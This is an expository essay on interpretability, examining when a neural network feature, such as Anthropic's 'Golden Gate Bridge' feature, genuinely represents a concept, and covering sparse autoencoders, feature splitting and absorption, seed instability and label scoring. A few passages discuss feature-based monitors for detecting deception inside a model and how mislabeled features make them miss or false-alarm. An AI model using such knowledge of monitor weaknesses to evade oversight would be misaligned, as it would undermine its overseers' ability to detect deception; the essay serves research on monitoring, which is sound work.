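# What makes an internal neural feature represent a concept

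## What it means to say that a feature represents a concept

Interpretability is the study of what goes on inside trained neural networks, the systems behind language models and image classifiers. Much of the work consists of picking out parts of a network, looking at the inputs that activate them, and labelling them in ordinary words. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) did this for Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model made by their employer, Anthropic. They labelled one part, numbered 34M/31164353, "Golden Gate Bridge". Other parts have labels such as "Brain sciences" and "Transit infrastructure", and a few that particularly interested the researchers relate to lying and deception.

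When we say that a feature represents the Golden Gate Bridge, we make three claims, some of which can be true while others are false. The first is that the feature represents something, rather than merely reacting. The second is that it represents the bridge and not, say, San Francisco. The third is that its content is as broad or as narrow as its label, so that it covers this one bridge and not large bridges or famous landmarks in general. Philosophers have argued about such claims for decades when discussing brains and thoughts. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) points out that interpretability researchers take on the same questions whenever they explain a network by what its parts represent.

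### Vehicle, content and concept

A neural network turns its input into lists of numbers, layer by layer, computing each list from earlier ones. A feature is a part of this computation whose activity researchers take to carry information. It may be a single unit or a direction, which is a fixed pattern across many units. Templeton's team found its features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the first one's activity as a sum of a few simpler parts. A feature's activation is a number that measures how strongly the feature is active on a given input. This number is zero for most features on most inputs, and a feature fires when its activation rises above zero.

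People in the field also use the word "feature" for properties of the input. *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, a LessWrong essay, collects examples from two influential papers. One paper describes weights that connect features inside the network, but elsewhere describes neurons that recognise "dog related features" in the picture. Both uses continue in recent work. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) uses the word for a pattern in the input data that a layer encodes, while Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, use it for a geometric structure in the space of a model's activations.

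Philosophers distinguish between a vehicle, the internal state that does the representing, and its content, which is what it represents. On a road map, the printed lines are vehicles and the roads are their content. Finding that a particular direction in a particular layer does the representing identifies the vehicle but doesn't establish its content. Feature 34M/31164353 is a vehicle, and its content is the Golden Gate Bridge if its label is correct.

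Barez and colleagues define a feature as always having an associated concept, whose presence the feature's activation predicts and to which the feature is causally relevant. Under this definition, calling something a feature already partly answers the question of whether it represents a concept. It is therefore safer to use "feature" only for the vehicle, whether or not it represents a concept.

A concept, in the sense that matters for labels, is a general content that applies to every member of some kind. Its extension is everything it applies to, so the extension of "coffee" includes every cup of coffee that anyone has poured or will pour. By this standard, "Golden Gate Bridge" names an individual rather than a concept, while "Transit infrastructure" names a broad concept, since the feature with that label fires on trains, ferries, tunnels, bridges and wormholes. Barez and colleagues add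 that a concept need not have a natural description in any human language, so the right content for a feature may be one that nobody has a word for. Cognitive scientists often use the term differently. Shea (2024), in *Concepts*, reserves it for the mental representation itself, which makes a concept a vehicle that carries content rather than the content.

Some work defines a concept by its extension, the set of things it applies to, because extensions are easy to count. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) defines a concept as a set of data points, which gives a clear measure of how well the set people have in mind matches the set a model picks out. It also shows that the match is many-to-many, and that starting from a concept and looking for its feature can give different pairs from starting from a feature and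 looking for its concept. But this definition cannot distinguish two concepts that have the same members in the dataset. Concepts can differ while picking out the same thing. Shea gives the example of Babylonian astronomers, who had one concept for the morning star and another for the evening star without realising that both were Venus. A dataset also contains only a sample of the things a useful concept applies to.

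### Reacting, representing and being wrong

The "job description challenge", as the philosopher William Ramsey calls it, is to explain what makes something, such as a feature, a representation at all. He separates this from the question of what gives a representation its content. Ward (2026), in *Directive representation and the Job Description Challenge*, sets out Ramsey's reasoning. Scientists often count a state as representing a condition because that condition reliably activates it. Ramsey replies that far too many things pass this test. The immune system responds consistently to infections, but nobody would describe its role as representing them. If Ramsey is right, even a clean record of what makes a feature fire does not show that it represents anything. Several philosophers think he was too quick to deny that such detectors represent. One of them, Rupert, holds that a detector does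 represent once it is part of a cognitive system. Ward does not take a side on this question.

On most accounts, a feature represents a concept only if the system also uses it. In *The Concept of Representation in ML*, Landau and Keren (2026) accept that engineers usually use "representation" to mean any internal encoding that a model can operate on. Philosophers also require the state to play the right kind of role in the system. For Williams and colleagues, that role is to encode information about something external and so drive appropriate behaviour. In an experiment described in a reissue of the Anthropic paper *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), researchers held the Golden Gate feature at ten times its highest recorded activation, and the model began to identify itself as the bridge. So the rest of the network does respond to the feature in a way that fits its label, though this was at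 an activation far above any recorded.

Evidence about use also raises the question of whether a feature's content is descriptive or directive. Ward distinguishes descriptive states, which carry information about the world, from directive states, which shape what a system does. Another feature in *Scaling Monosemanticity* fires on mistakes in computer code, and when the researchers artificially increased its activation on correct code, the model produced an error message. The label "code error" fits both a descriptive content, "there is a mistake here", and a directive one, "print an error message". Ward would accept the directive content only if the state could bring about its outcome through different behaviours. She regards a state that sets off one fixed reaction, such as the contraction of the heart, as a mere trigger.

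A representation must also be able to be wrong, and this requirement matters more than any other for labelling features. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* explains it by contrasting two kinds of meaning. Smoke in a forest means fire, and a patient's spots mean measles, but only in the sense that one goes with the other. If there is no fire, the smoke never meant fire. The sentence "Colleen currently has measles", however, keeps its meaning even when Colleen is well. Thoughts also keep their meaning when they are false. Someone who sees a fox in poor light and takes it for a dog has a false thought about a dog. This is called misrepresentation, and it happens when a vehicle is active for something outside its content.

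If a feature's content were simply whatever made it fire, the feature could never fire wrongly, and calling it a representation would add nothing to the list of its firings. Researchers do not treat their labels this way. *Scaling Monosemanticity* reports that the Golden Gate Bridge feature also fires weakly on other San Francisco landmarks, but it keeps the label and offers several explanations. The strength of the activation might reflect the model's confidence that the bridge is present, or the feature might fire strongly for central cases and weakly for related ideas. The autoencoder might also separate features imperfectly, features with overlapping directions might interfere with each other, or the label might be slightly off.

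If interference is to blame, the feature still means the bridge and the firing is an error. If the label is wrong, the firing may have been correct and the mistake is the researcher's. We cannot tell from the list of firings which explanation is right, because the list is the same in both cases. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem: why does a state mean "dog" and sometimes occur in error, rather than mean "dog or fox" and never occur in error? Shea makes a similar observation about people. Someone who believes that arthritis can occur in muscles still has a concept that refers to inflammation of the joints, but applies it wrongly. How a thinker sorts things therefore does not straightforwardly settle what the thinker's concept refers to.

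### The generality problem

With room for error in place, the difficulty about breadth has two halves.

One question is what makes a feature about a kind of thing, and not just about the instances the network has met so far. The Golden Gate feature has fired on a finite number of texts, but its label is meant to hold for the bridge wherever it turns up, including in texts nobody has written yet. *Scaling Monosemanticity* reports that the feature fired strongly on the first sentence of the Wikipedia article on the bridge in several languages, with any English in brackets removed. It also fires on pictures of the bridge, although the autoencoder had learned from text alone. This counts against the idea that the feature is tied to one string of English letters. But a tendency to fire on new cases does not by itself make those firings correct, which being about the kind would require.

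The other half is the question of which kind the state is about when many fit. Any instance belongs to many kinds. The bridge in San Francisco is also a suspension bridge, a landmark and a piece of transit infrastructure, so a feature that fires on it fires on an example of each. Researchers faced this problem with the code-error feature in *Scaling Monosemanticity*. They first saw it fire on a misspelt variable, "rihgt", in a short Python program. To check whether it was specific to Python, they tried similar bugs in two other programming languages, C and Scheme, and it fired there too. They then tested whether it detected typing errors in general by putting the same misspelling in ordinary English prose, where it did not fire. It could still have been a feature for typing errors in code, but they found that it also fires on division by zero and on invalid input to a function. They settled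 on "a broad variety of errors in code", and added that they had not shown it to cover all of them.

Each trial ruled out a candidate label that was too broad or too narrow, but none could rule out labels that agree with the favoured one on everything tried so far, and there are always some. The procedure is a good way to reduce the number of candidates, but it doesn't explain what would make the last one left correct.

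"Generality problem" is only a descriptive name for this pair of questions, and two established terms sound similar. Gareth Evans's generality constraint, which Shea describes, requires that a thinker be able to recombine concepts freely, so that anyone who can think that Anji loves Bryce can also think that Bryce loves Anji. In the theory of knowledge, the generality problem for reliabilism is the problem of determining which general type of process produced a given belief, since only a type can be reliable or unreliable.

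### Feature F

As a hypothetical example, suppose a language model has a feature called F. A researcher runs the model on 10,000 passages sorted by topic and records where F fires.

| Topic of the passage | Passages | Passages on which F fires |
|---|---|---|
| Coffee | 200 | 180 |
| Tea and other hot drinks | 300 | 90 |
| Coffins | 20 | 10 |
| Other things | 9,480 | 20 |
| Total | 10,000 | 300 |

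The 20 strongest firings of F are all on passages about coffee, so a researcher who looked only at those would label the feature "coffee". *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a critique on LessWrong, raises a similar worry about a real label, pointing out that the Anthropic team's own scoring rates the bridge as irrelevant to the median text on which the Golden Gate feature is active. A reader replied that strong activations affect the model's output more than weak ones do, and the Anthropic researchers make the same defence. That is a fair reason to give strong firings more weight, but hardly a reason to ignore the rest, which in F's case include 120 firings on passages that are not about coffee.

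Whether those 120 firings are mistakes depends on what F represents. If F represents coffee, all 120 are mistakes, and F also fails to fire on 20 passages where it should. If it represents hot drinks, only 30 firings are mistakes, but F misses 230 of the 500 passages it should catch. If it represents "one of these 300 passages", it makes no mistakes, but the label is useless for passages outside the sample. We therefore have to assume a content before we can count errors, and we can't infer the content from the count without a rule about which errors matter and which labels are admissible. The example also raises both halves of the generality problem. Nothing in the table explains how F could represent coffee that no passage in the sample mentions, and the coffin passages suggest that F might represent a kind of word, one that starts with "coff".

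Which of these is right matters outside philosophy to anyone who wants to use a feature's label. Williams and colleagues describe a major hope for the field, that researchers will detect unsafe processing, such as deception, inside a model whose outward behaviour gives no sign of it. The simplest monitor for this would raise an alarm whenever a chosen feature fires, so if the feature had the wrong label, the monitor would detect the wrong thing.

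The error rates in the table are enough to predict how a monitor will perform only as long as new inputs resemble the sample. On different inputs, an engineer needs a correct label for what the feature represents to know what to expect. If F responds to spelling, for example, a coffee monitor built on it will miss a Russian recipe for coffee and flag a price list for coffins. This matters for a deception monitor because it is supposed to work in situations that nobody managed to include in the sample.

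Templeton and colleagues warn against reading too much into features related to lying, because knowing about lies, being capable of lying and actually lying are different things. A monitor based on a feature that represents the topic of lying would raise a false alarm in response to a crime novel, and it might miss the model misleading a customer about a refund. This argument rests on how such a monitor would work, not on a recorded accident, but Barez and colleagues already advise the precaution it supports. They argue that when a detector flags deceptive reasoning, researchers still need to intervene on the model to find out whether the alarm is false.

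## Choosing the internal unit

Before recording what makes a feature fire, a researcher has to decide which part of the network to treat as the feature. It could be a single neuron, a direction across many neurons, one unit of a sparse autoencoder, or a larger region of the space of activations. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, recommend treating this choice as a hypothesis, because researchers tend to assume that a network is organised at whatever level their method gave promising results. The choice also affects how general a feature's content appears, since the same activity can look like one broad concept or several narrow ones.

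### Neurons and superposition

The neuron is the obvious candidate. Some neurons respond to one recognisable thing, but many are polysemantic, which means that they respond to several apparently unrelated concepts. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) mentions a neuron in an image classifier that responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars, and another in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

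The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. Suppose a layer has only two neurons, whose activities can be positive or negative, and the network must represent three topics. Two neurons define a plane, which has room for only two directions at right angles, but three directions fit if they point 120 degrees apart.

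| Topic | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Coffee | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Chess | −0.97 | 0.26 |
| Rain | 0.26 | −0.97 |

A text about coffee alone produces an activity of 0.71 in both neurons. To read off a topic, a later layer multiplies each neuron's activity by the number in that topic's row and adds the results. This gives 1 for coffee and −0.5 for both chess and rain, so the layer gets the right answer if it treats negative readings as zero. A text about coffee and chess produces activities of −0.26 and 0.97, and each topic reads 0.5, half the correct value. If all three topics are present, the activities cancel out and all three read zero. The arrangement works well only if the topics rarely occur together.

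Neuron 1 is positive for coffee and rain, and neuron 2 is positive for coffee and chess. Neither neuron on its own picks out a single topic, even though the network can distinguish the three topics when only one is present.

Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, give a formula for the average interference between two overlapping features. The formula multiplies the overlap of their directions by how often both features are active together, and by the average product of their strengths when they are. In the example, every pair has an overlap of −0.5. If coffee and chess occur together at full strength in one text out of 100, their interference is −0.5 × 0.01 × 1 = −0.005. If they never occur together, their interference is zero, whatever the angle between their directions.

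A neuron can become polysemantic without superposition. Bricken and colleagues imagine a model with a single on-off neuron and four equally common inputs, A, B, C and D, which never occur together and are each followed by a different word. If the neuron fires only for A, the model predicts perfectly on A and otherwise gives three words equal probability, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.8. If it fires for A and B, the model always gives two words equal probability, and the loss falls to ln 2, or about 0.7. Training therefore favours the mixed neuron. In this case "A or B" is a fair description of how the neuron divides the inputs, not a sloppy description of a neuron for A.

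*Feature Integration Spaces* (Claflin, 2026) suggests that a mixed neuron may encode a relation. A neuron that responds to both "late" and "party" might be computing something like "fashionable" instead of storing two separate concepts. The evidence is fairly thin and comes from one language model. Adding a component for combinations of features reduced a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction error. But in the first version of the experiment, 95.5% of the correction came from linear combinations, some of which a larger autoencoder might have learned anyway.

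### Directions and sparse autoencoders

If concepts lie along directions that involve several neurons, the direction is a better unit than the neuron. A researcher who already has a concept in mind can look for its direction with a linear probe. This simple classifier learns from labelled examples which weighted sum of neuron activities best separates cases with the concept from cases without it. But a probe can only find concepts that someone thought to look for. Hu and colleagues add that detecting a concept in a network's activity doesn't show that the network uses it.

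Sparse autoencoders reverse the order: they find directions first and leave the labelling for later. Bricken and colleagues trained theirs on 8 billion samples of activity from a layer of 512 neurons. Each unit of the autoencoder, or latent, has an activation computed from the layer's activity *x*:

fᵢ(x) = ReLU(wᵢ · (x − b) + cᵢ)

Here *b* is a baseline that the autoencoder subtracts from every input. The product with wᵢ measures how far the remainder points in the direction that latent *i* detects. The offset cᵢ works as a threshold, and ReLU replaces negative results with zero, so the latent fires only when the match is good enough. From these activations the autoencoder rebuilds the original activity:

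x̂ = b + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

Each dᵢ is the direction that latent *i* contributes when it fires, and its length stays fixed at one. Training adjusts all these numbers to reduce a loss with two terms:

Loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x)

The first term penalises any difference between the original activity and the reconstruction. The second penalises the total activation of the latents, which pushes most of them to zero on any given input. A larger λ makes the latents sparser but the reconstruction less accurate. If the directions did not have a fixed length, the autoencoder could reduce the penalty by shrinking every activation and lengthening every direction to match. Many later autoencoders replace the penalty with a rule called TopK, which keeps only the *k* largest activations on each input.

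Nothing in the loss refers to concepts or to what the rest of the network does with *x*. Researchers hope that the latents that reconstruct the activity most efficiently will also be meaningful, and often they seem to be. But because training favours efficiency, it can also produce latents whose boundaries don't match those of any concept.

### How size changes the content

Researchers choose the number of latents, and this choice affects how general each latent looks. Bricken and colleagues trained autoencoders of several sizes on the same layer and compared the latents for base64, a way of writing arbitrary data as a string of letters, digits and a few symbols. With 512 latents, a single one fired on all base64 text. With 4,096, three latents together fired on about the same text, and with 16,384 there were many more base64 latents, a pattern they called feature splitting.

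Of the three latents in the middle-sized autoencoder, one responded more to letters and another to digits. The third fired on base64 strings that encode ordinary text, which the researchers worked out after noticing that it responded strongly to a fragment that decodes to six spaces. "Base64" was a good label for the latent in the small autoencoder but would have been too broad for any of these three, even though the underlying network was the same. Splitting also narrows a latent's effect on the model's output. A latent for "the" in mathematical prose raised the probability of words like "denominator" and "theorem", while a split version for machine learning raised the probability of "dataset" and "classifier".

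Feature F, the invented example, could easily change in the same way. If F is a latent, a smaller autoencoder might instead have a latent that fires on most passages about hot drinks, and a larger autoencoder might have separate latents for espresso, coffee shops and coffee beans. The set of 300 passages on which F fires therefore depends on the size of the autoencoder.

Splitting is fairly harmless if the narrower latents follow clear rules. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found an example in autoencoders for the language model Gemma 2 2B, where one latent fired on words starting with a lowercase "l" and another on words starting with a capital "L". They also found a less orderly kind, which they called feature absorption. The model can name the first letter of a word, so they trained a probe for each letter and looked for the latent that best matched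 it. In one autoencoder, latent 6510 appeared to mean "starts with S" and scored 0.81 as a classifier, where 1 means no misses and no false alarms. Yet it did not fire on "short", which the probe classified correctly and the model could spell.

Another latent, 1085, fired on "short" and its variants, and the information about the first letter had moved into it. Its component along the "starts with S" direction was about a fifth as large as latent 6510's, but it activated about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount of "starts with S". When the researchers switched off latent 1085, the model's preference for the letter S fell sharply. Switching it off had no significant effect if they first removed its "starts with S" component.

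The penalty in the loss explains why. Suppose "starts with S" and "short" have directions at right angles, and both are present at strength 1. Two latents, one for each, give a penalty proportional to 1 + 1 = 2. A single latent pointing halfway between them rebuilds the same activity with an activation of √2 ≈ 1.41. Since "short" always starts with S, the loss is lower if the specific latent carries both and the general one stays at zero. Chanin and colleagues confirmed this in a small simulation with four artificial features. The autoencoder recovered all four when they occurred independently, but when one occurred only alongside another, the latent for the more general feature stopped firing whenever both were present. They also found absorption in every language-model autoencoder they tested, and more of it in larger and sparser ones.

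This makes it harder to judge a latent by what it misses. F fires on 180 of the 200 coffee passages. If the other 20 are all about espresso, and an espresso latent fires on them, the network may still register coffee there through a different vehicle, in which case the network has made no mistake. But we would still have to decide whether F means "coffee" and fails on espresso, or means "coffee other than espresso" and never fails, which is the disjunction problem in reverse.

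Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, asked whether there is a right size of autoencoder. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (no unit breaks down into smaller ones). To test completeness, they inserted latents from larger autoencoders into smaller ones trained on the same layer of GPT-2. Adding latents with no close counterpart in the smaller autoencoder tended to improve its reconstructions, so it had been missing information. One such latent, for the phrase "make sure", appeared in an autoencoder with 1,536 latents but not in one with 768.

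"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" tests whether an autoencoder's latents can be broken into smaller parts by training a second autoencoder, a meta-SAE, on their directions. The meta-SAE described 49,152 latents using 2,304 "meta-latents", with about four for each latent. The meta-latents for an Albert Einstein latent included ones for scientists, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E. Given only the descriptions of a latent's meta-latents, a language model picked the correct latent out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

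The same pressure towards economy could produce such compounds. A network might represent coloured shapes using three colours and three shapes. An autoencoder with six latents could learn one for each colour and shape. One with nine could instead learn all nine combinations, such as "blue square", and would then need only one active latent per picture instead of two. A narrow label on a latent may therefore reflect the size of the autoencoder more than a specific concept in the network. However, the meta-SAE accounted for only 55% of the variance in the directions, and even if a direction can be broken into meaningful parts, the network may not build it from those parts.

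### Latents that change from run to run

Two autoencoders of the same size, trained on the same data, can also learn different features if they start from different random weights, which are determined by a number called the seed. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, changed only the seed and paired up the latents from different runs that pointed in the most similar directions. With 131,000 latents on a layer of Llama 3 8B, only 30% had a close match in the other run. With about 32,000 latents on the much smaller Pythia 160M, the figure was 42%. Across nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of the latents in any one run appeared in none of the others.

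Some of the unmatched latents were interpretable. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its automatically generated label predicted its firing well, but the other run had no similar latent. A clear label therefore doesn't show that another run would produce the same latent. Agreement between runs depends partly on the method. Autoencoders trained with the penalty in the loss above agreed more than those trained with the TopK rule, and larger autoencoders agreed less than smaller ones.

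In a larger experiment on GPT-2, described in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK autoencoders with 16,384 latents each and counted how often each latent reappeared. About 52% were stable, with a match in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% were unstable, with a match in at most 5%. These numbers look better than Paulo and Belrose's, but the autoencoders were smaller and the rule for counting a match was looser. With longer training, the share of unstable latents levelled off at about 8%.

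Stable and unstable latents also differ in what they respond to. Labels for unstable latents mention substrings 39% of the time, compared with 11% for stable ones. Labels for stable latents more often describe phrases and broader categories of meaning. Removing unstable latents also affected the model's predictions much less than removing stable ones, even when the researchers removed four times as many. If F turned out to track the letters "coff" rather than the drink, it would resemble the unstable latents.

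Although the unstable latents differed between runs, together they occupied much the same part of the activation space. Gerasimov and colleagues describe this part as a subspace, the higher-dimensional counterpart of a flat plane. The same plane can be described with many different pairs of axes. To test whether this could explain the instability, the team built artificial data with 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. Autoencoders recovered the other 80 almost perfectly in every run. They also recovered structure where the 20 lay, but divided it up differently each time, so a given latent reappeared in only about a quarter of runs.

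*From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) offers a theoretical reason to expect this. Within a group of latents that are active together, an autoencoder can often replace one set of directions with another with little increase in its loss. The starting weights therefore influence which set it learns, but have less effect on the subspace those directions span.

This is good evidence that the disagreement between runs is not pure noise, but it doesn't give us a better unit to label. In GPT-2, the unstable latents spanned roughly 60% of the available dimensions. A region that large might be reproducible and still be far too large to represent a single concept such as coffee. Gerasimov and colleagues also say they haven't shown that every unstable latent arises this way. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports a possible exception in a model that predicts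 protein structure. For some structural motifs, the subspaces found with different seeds had an overlap of only 0.13, compared with 0.36 for latents that tracked single amino acids.

### The strong feature hypothesis

Some interpretability plans depend on a model having one correct set of features. Paulo and Belrose cite the hope that researchers could list every feature in a model and use the list to check, for example, that the model will never lie. This would work only if the strong feature hypothesis were true, meaning that all of the network's computation ran through directions and each direction had a single meaning that people could understand on its own. There is a good deal of evidence for the weaker claim that networks represent many concepts as directions, but that claim isn't enough to support the plan.

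In 2023, Bricken and colleagues came close to the strong version. They conjectured that an autoencoder of unlimited size would return an idealised set of "true features", which smaller autoencoders only approximate. But they took no position on whether models are really made of features or whether features are just a convenient description. Later results on absorption, meta-latents and random seeds have made the conjecture harder to defend, at least for sparse autoencoders as researchers now train them.

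Critics of the strong hypothesis also object, more generally, that nobody has a clear standard for what counts as a single concept. "Dog" might be one concept or a combination of all the breeds, and if "dog" and "greyhound" should each have a latent, it is hard to say where the list should end. Making the autoencoder larger doesn't settle this, because a large enough one could assign a latent to every data point, which would catalogue the data completely without explaining it.

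Networks may also contain parts that have a specific function but no meaning in terms of the input. For example, a computer program that repeats a step ten times keeps a counter, and listing the inputs that change it would tell us little about its purpose. A latent might also play different roles in different computations. Its meaning would then depend on the rest of the network, which is a step towards holism about meaning. Some knowledge may not be stored in a feature. A chess program can move its knights correctly without any component that represents the rule for how they move.

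These objections show how the strong hypothesis could be false, but they don't prove that it is. The experiments don't quite refute it either, since they test what autoencoders find, and a network could have a true set of features that autoencoders divide up badly. In GPT-2, for instance, the stable latents could belong to such a set while the unstable ones do not, and this would fit the results. Leask and colleagues say they are uncertain whether canonical units exist.

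Another reply is to keep the features but give up the idea that one set of them is correct. Paulo and Belrose suggest treating the latents as a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of the activation space, and Leask and colleagues advise researchers to try several sizes and use whichever suits the task. On this view, a unit can be useful, and its label true, without being the only correct one. A network could have one direction for coffee and another for hot drinks, and finding one would not be evidence against the other.

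I think this reply works for claims that a feature is present, but not for claims that one is absent. We can support the claim that a latent represents coffee with evidence about that latent, but to say that a model has no feature for deception, we would need to know that our list of features was complete. Leask and colleagues' results give us reason to doubt that any autoencoder provides such a list.

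### What speaks for each unit

The case for neurons is that they exist whether or not anyone trains an autoencoder, so they can't be artefacts of that method. Hu and colleagues point to work on image models in which changing the activity of single interpretable neurons changed the model's behaviour, but they also cite evidence that a neuron's selectivity can be a poor guide to its importance. Neurons vary more between networks than latents do. When Bricken and colleagues compared two small language models trained from different seeds, the typical latent in one had a correlation of 0.72 with its closest match in the other, compared with 0.46 for neurons.

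A probe direction is the best choice when the concept is known in advance and labelled examples are available. In the first-letter experiments, no autoencoder's latents matched the probes. Latents are more useful when nobody knows what to look for. For example, no one would have thought to train a probe for base64 strings that encode ordinary text.

Subspaces suit concepts that don't fit on a single line. Leask and colleagues mention earlier work in which a group of GPT-2 latents traced a circle for the days of the week. A circle needs two dimensions, and Tuesday is a position on it rather than a direction that is more or less active. But a subspace isn't simply active or inactive, so a researcher has to specify which region corresponds to which concept before counting errors.

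Training several more autoencoders with different seeds is worthwhile before settling on a label for a latent such as F. Gerasimov and colleagues tried their method on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights, which had learned nothing. Many of its latents still received labels that scored well, but hardly any of those latents reappeared when the seed changed.

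## Recording what the unit responds to and scoring a label

Researchers label neurons and latents in much the same way. They run the network on a large sample of inputs and record the unit's activation on each one. A person or a language model looks at some of the inputs that activate the unit and proposes a description. Another person or model then uses only the description to predict how the unit will respond to new inputs, and the researchers compare the predictions with the real activations.

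*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) follows a careful version of this routine. It uses two separate sets of articles, each containing about 500,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). A language model receives up to ten of a latent's strongest firings from the first set, plus five from each quarter of its firings when ranked by strength, and writes a description. A second language model uses the description to predict whether the latent fires on passages from the other set. These include up to 50 active passages, spread over the same four ranges of strength, and 50 random inactive ones. A harder version of the test uses inactive passages on which a latent with a similar direction fires.

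Scoring a description on separate articles keeps it from doing well just because it fits the examples it came from. The other choices, which firings to show and which inactive passages to include, can decide which label scores highest.

### What each method takes as evidence

Network Dissection, which Bau and colleagues introduced in 2017, labels neurons in image classifiers using pictures in which people have marked what each pixel shows. It finds the regions where each neuron is highly active, then gives the neuron the label of the concept in the dataset whose marked regions overlap most with them. Räz (2022), in *Emergence of Concepts in DNNs?*, mentions a network that learned to detect aeroplanes while learning to classify scenes such as airfields and hangars.

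Räz points out that this method can only return concepts in its dataset. If the right one is missing, the method still returns whichever fits best. Philosophers of science call this the "bad lot" argument: the best explanation on a list may be false because the true one isn't on it. Looking at the pictures directly doesn't entirely solve the problem, because a region that shows a plane also shows a tube with wings.

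Compositional explanations, due to Mu and Andreas, extend Network Dissection to polysemantic neurons. The method searches for a logical combination of concepts, such as "cat OR dog", whose regions overlap best with those where the neuron is active. A long enough combination can fit almost any record, so a better fit is not always a better label. *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) describes two variants. One divides a neuron's activations into five ranges and finds a combination for each, since the original method explained only the highest activations. The other describes a neuron as a weighted sum of concepts, such as "3 × dog + 2 × cat", which can capture a stronger response to one concept than to another.

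Concept activation vectors start from the concept instead of the unit. A user collects examples of a concept, such as striped things, along with random counterexamples, and trains a linear probe on them to find the concept's direction. The user can then measure how strongly the concept influences one of the network's outputs, such as "zebra". Users aren't limited to a fixed list of concepts, but Räz notes that defining a concept only through examples limits their control over its meaning. If all the striped examples are fabrics, the direction might represent fabric rather than stripes.

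For language models, the usual method today is to have another language model write the description. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, did this for every neuron in GPT-2 XL. They showed GPT-4 the text excerpts on which a neuron was most active, with the activation on each token, and asked it for a short explanation. A "simulator", also a language model, then read the explanation and predicted the neuron's activation on every token of other excerpts. The score is the correlation between the real activations *a* and the simulated ones *s*:

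ρ = (1/N) Σᵢ (aᵢ − μₐ)(sᵢ − μₛ) / (σₐ σₛ)

Here N is the number of tokens, μ is a mean and σ is a standard deviation. The score is 1 if the two sets of numbers rise and fall in exact proportion, and about 0 if they are unrelated.

Most of the explanations scored poorly. According to OpenAI's summary of the work, only a little over 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons had an explanation that scored at least 0.8, and most of those neurons were "not very interesting". GPT-4 also wrote worse explanations than people did. Scores improved when GPT-4 had to think of possible counterexamples and revise its explanation after seeing how the neuron responded to them.

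A low score could mean that the explanation is wrong, that the neuron has no short explanation, or that it represents a concept people have no word for. A high score may reflect the simulator's skill at spotting patterns rather than the quality of the description, as Feldhus and Kopf (2025) point out in their survey of the field, *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*.

Later work applied the method to latents and simplified the simulator's task. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) introduced detection scoring, in which the simulator only predicts whether the latent fires on a passage. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* also uses this approach. Feldhus and Kopf's survey covers detection along with tests that compare a unit's activity on inputs that do and do not fit the description, measure how similar the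 description is to a known correct label, rely on human judgement, or examine the unit's effect on the output.

### Scoring the labels for F

When a label and a unit each give a yes or no for every input, four numbers are enough to calculate the common scores: how many inputs there are, how many activate the unit, how many fall under the label, and how many do both. Writing A for the set of inputs that activate the unit and C for the set that falls under the concept:

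Precision = |A ∩ C| / |A|

Recall = |A ∩ C| / |C|

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Intersection over union = |A ∩ C| / |A ∪ C|

Precision is the share of firings that fall under the concept, and recall is the share of the concept's instances that cause firing. F1 combines the two and is high only if both are. Network Dissection uses intersection over union, with pixels in place of passages. This score equals F1 / (2 − F1), so it always ranks labels in the same order as F1.

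The invented feature F fires on 300 of 10,000 passages, including 180 of the 200 about coffee and 270 of the 500 about hot drinks of any kind.

| Label | Precision | Recall | F1 | Intersection over union | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.56 | 0.73 |
| Hot drinks | 0.90 | 0.54 | 0.675 | 0.51 | 0.69 |
| Text of any kind | 1.00 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.03 | Undefined |

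These correlations treat F as either on or off. With real activations, they would also depend on how strongly F fires. The last label's correlation is undefined because the label makes the same prediction for every passage.

"Coffee" is slightly ahead on the three combined scores. "Hot drinks" has better precision because it covers the 90 firings on tea and similar drinks, but worse recall because F doesn't fire on 230 of the passages the label covers. Precision alone can't show that a label is good, because a label that applies to everything covers every firing, as in the last row.

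Some researchers treat the label as a prediction of the unit's firing, which swaps precision and recall, so their numbers can't be compared directly with these. For example, EleutherAI, a research group that develops open tools for labelling latents, discusses a latent that fires on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". It says the label "the word 'stop'" has high recall and low precision, because the label covers all the firings but also many cases where the latent doesn't fire. By the definitions above, the same label has high precision and low recall.

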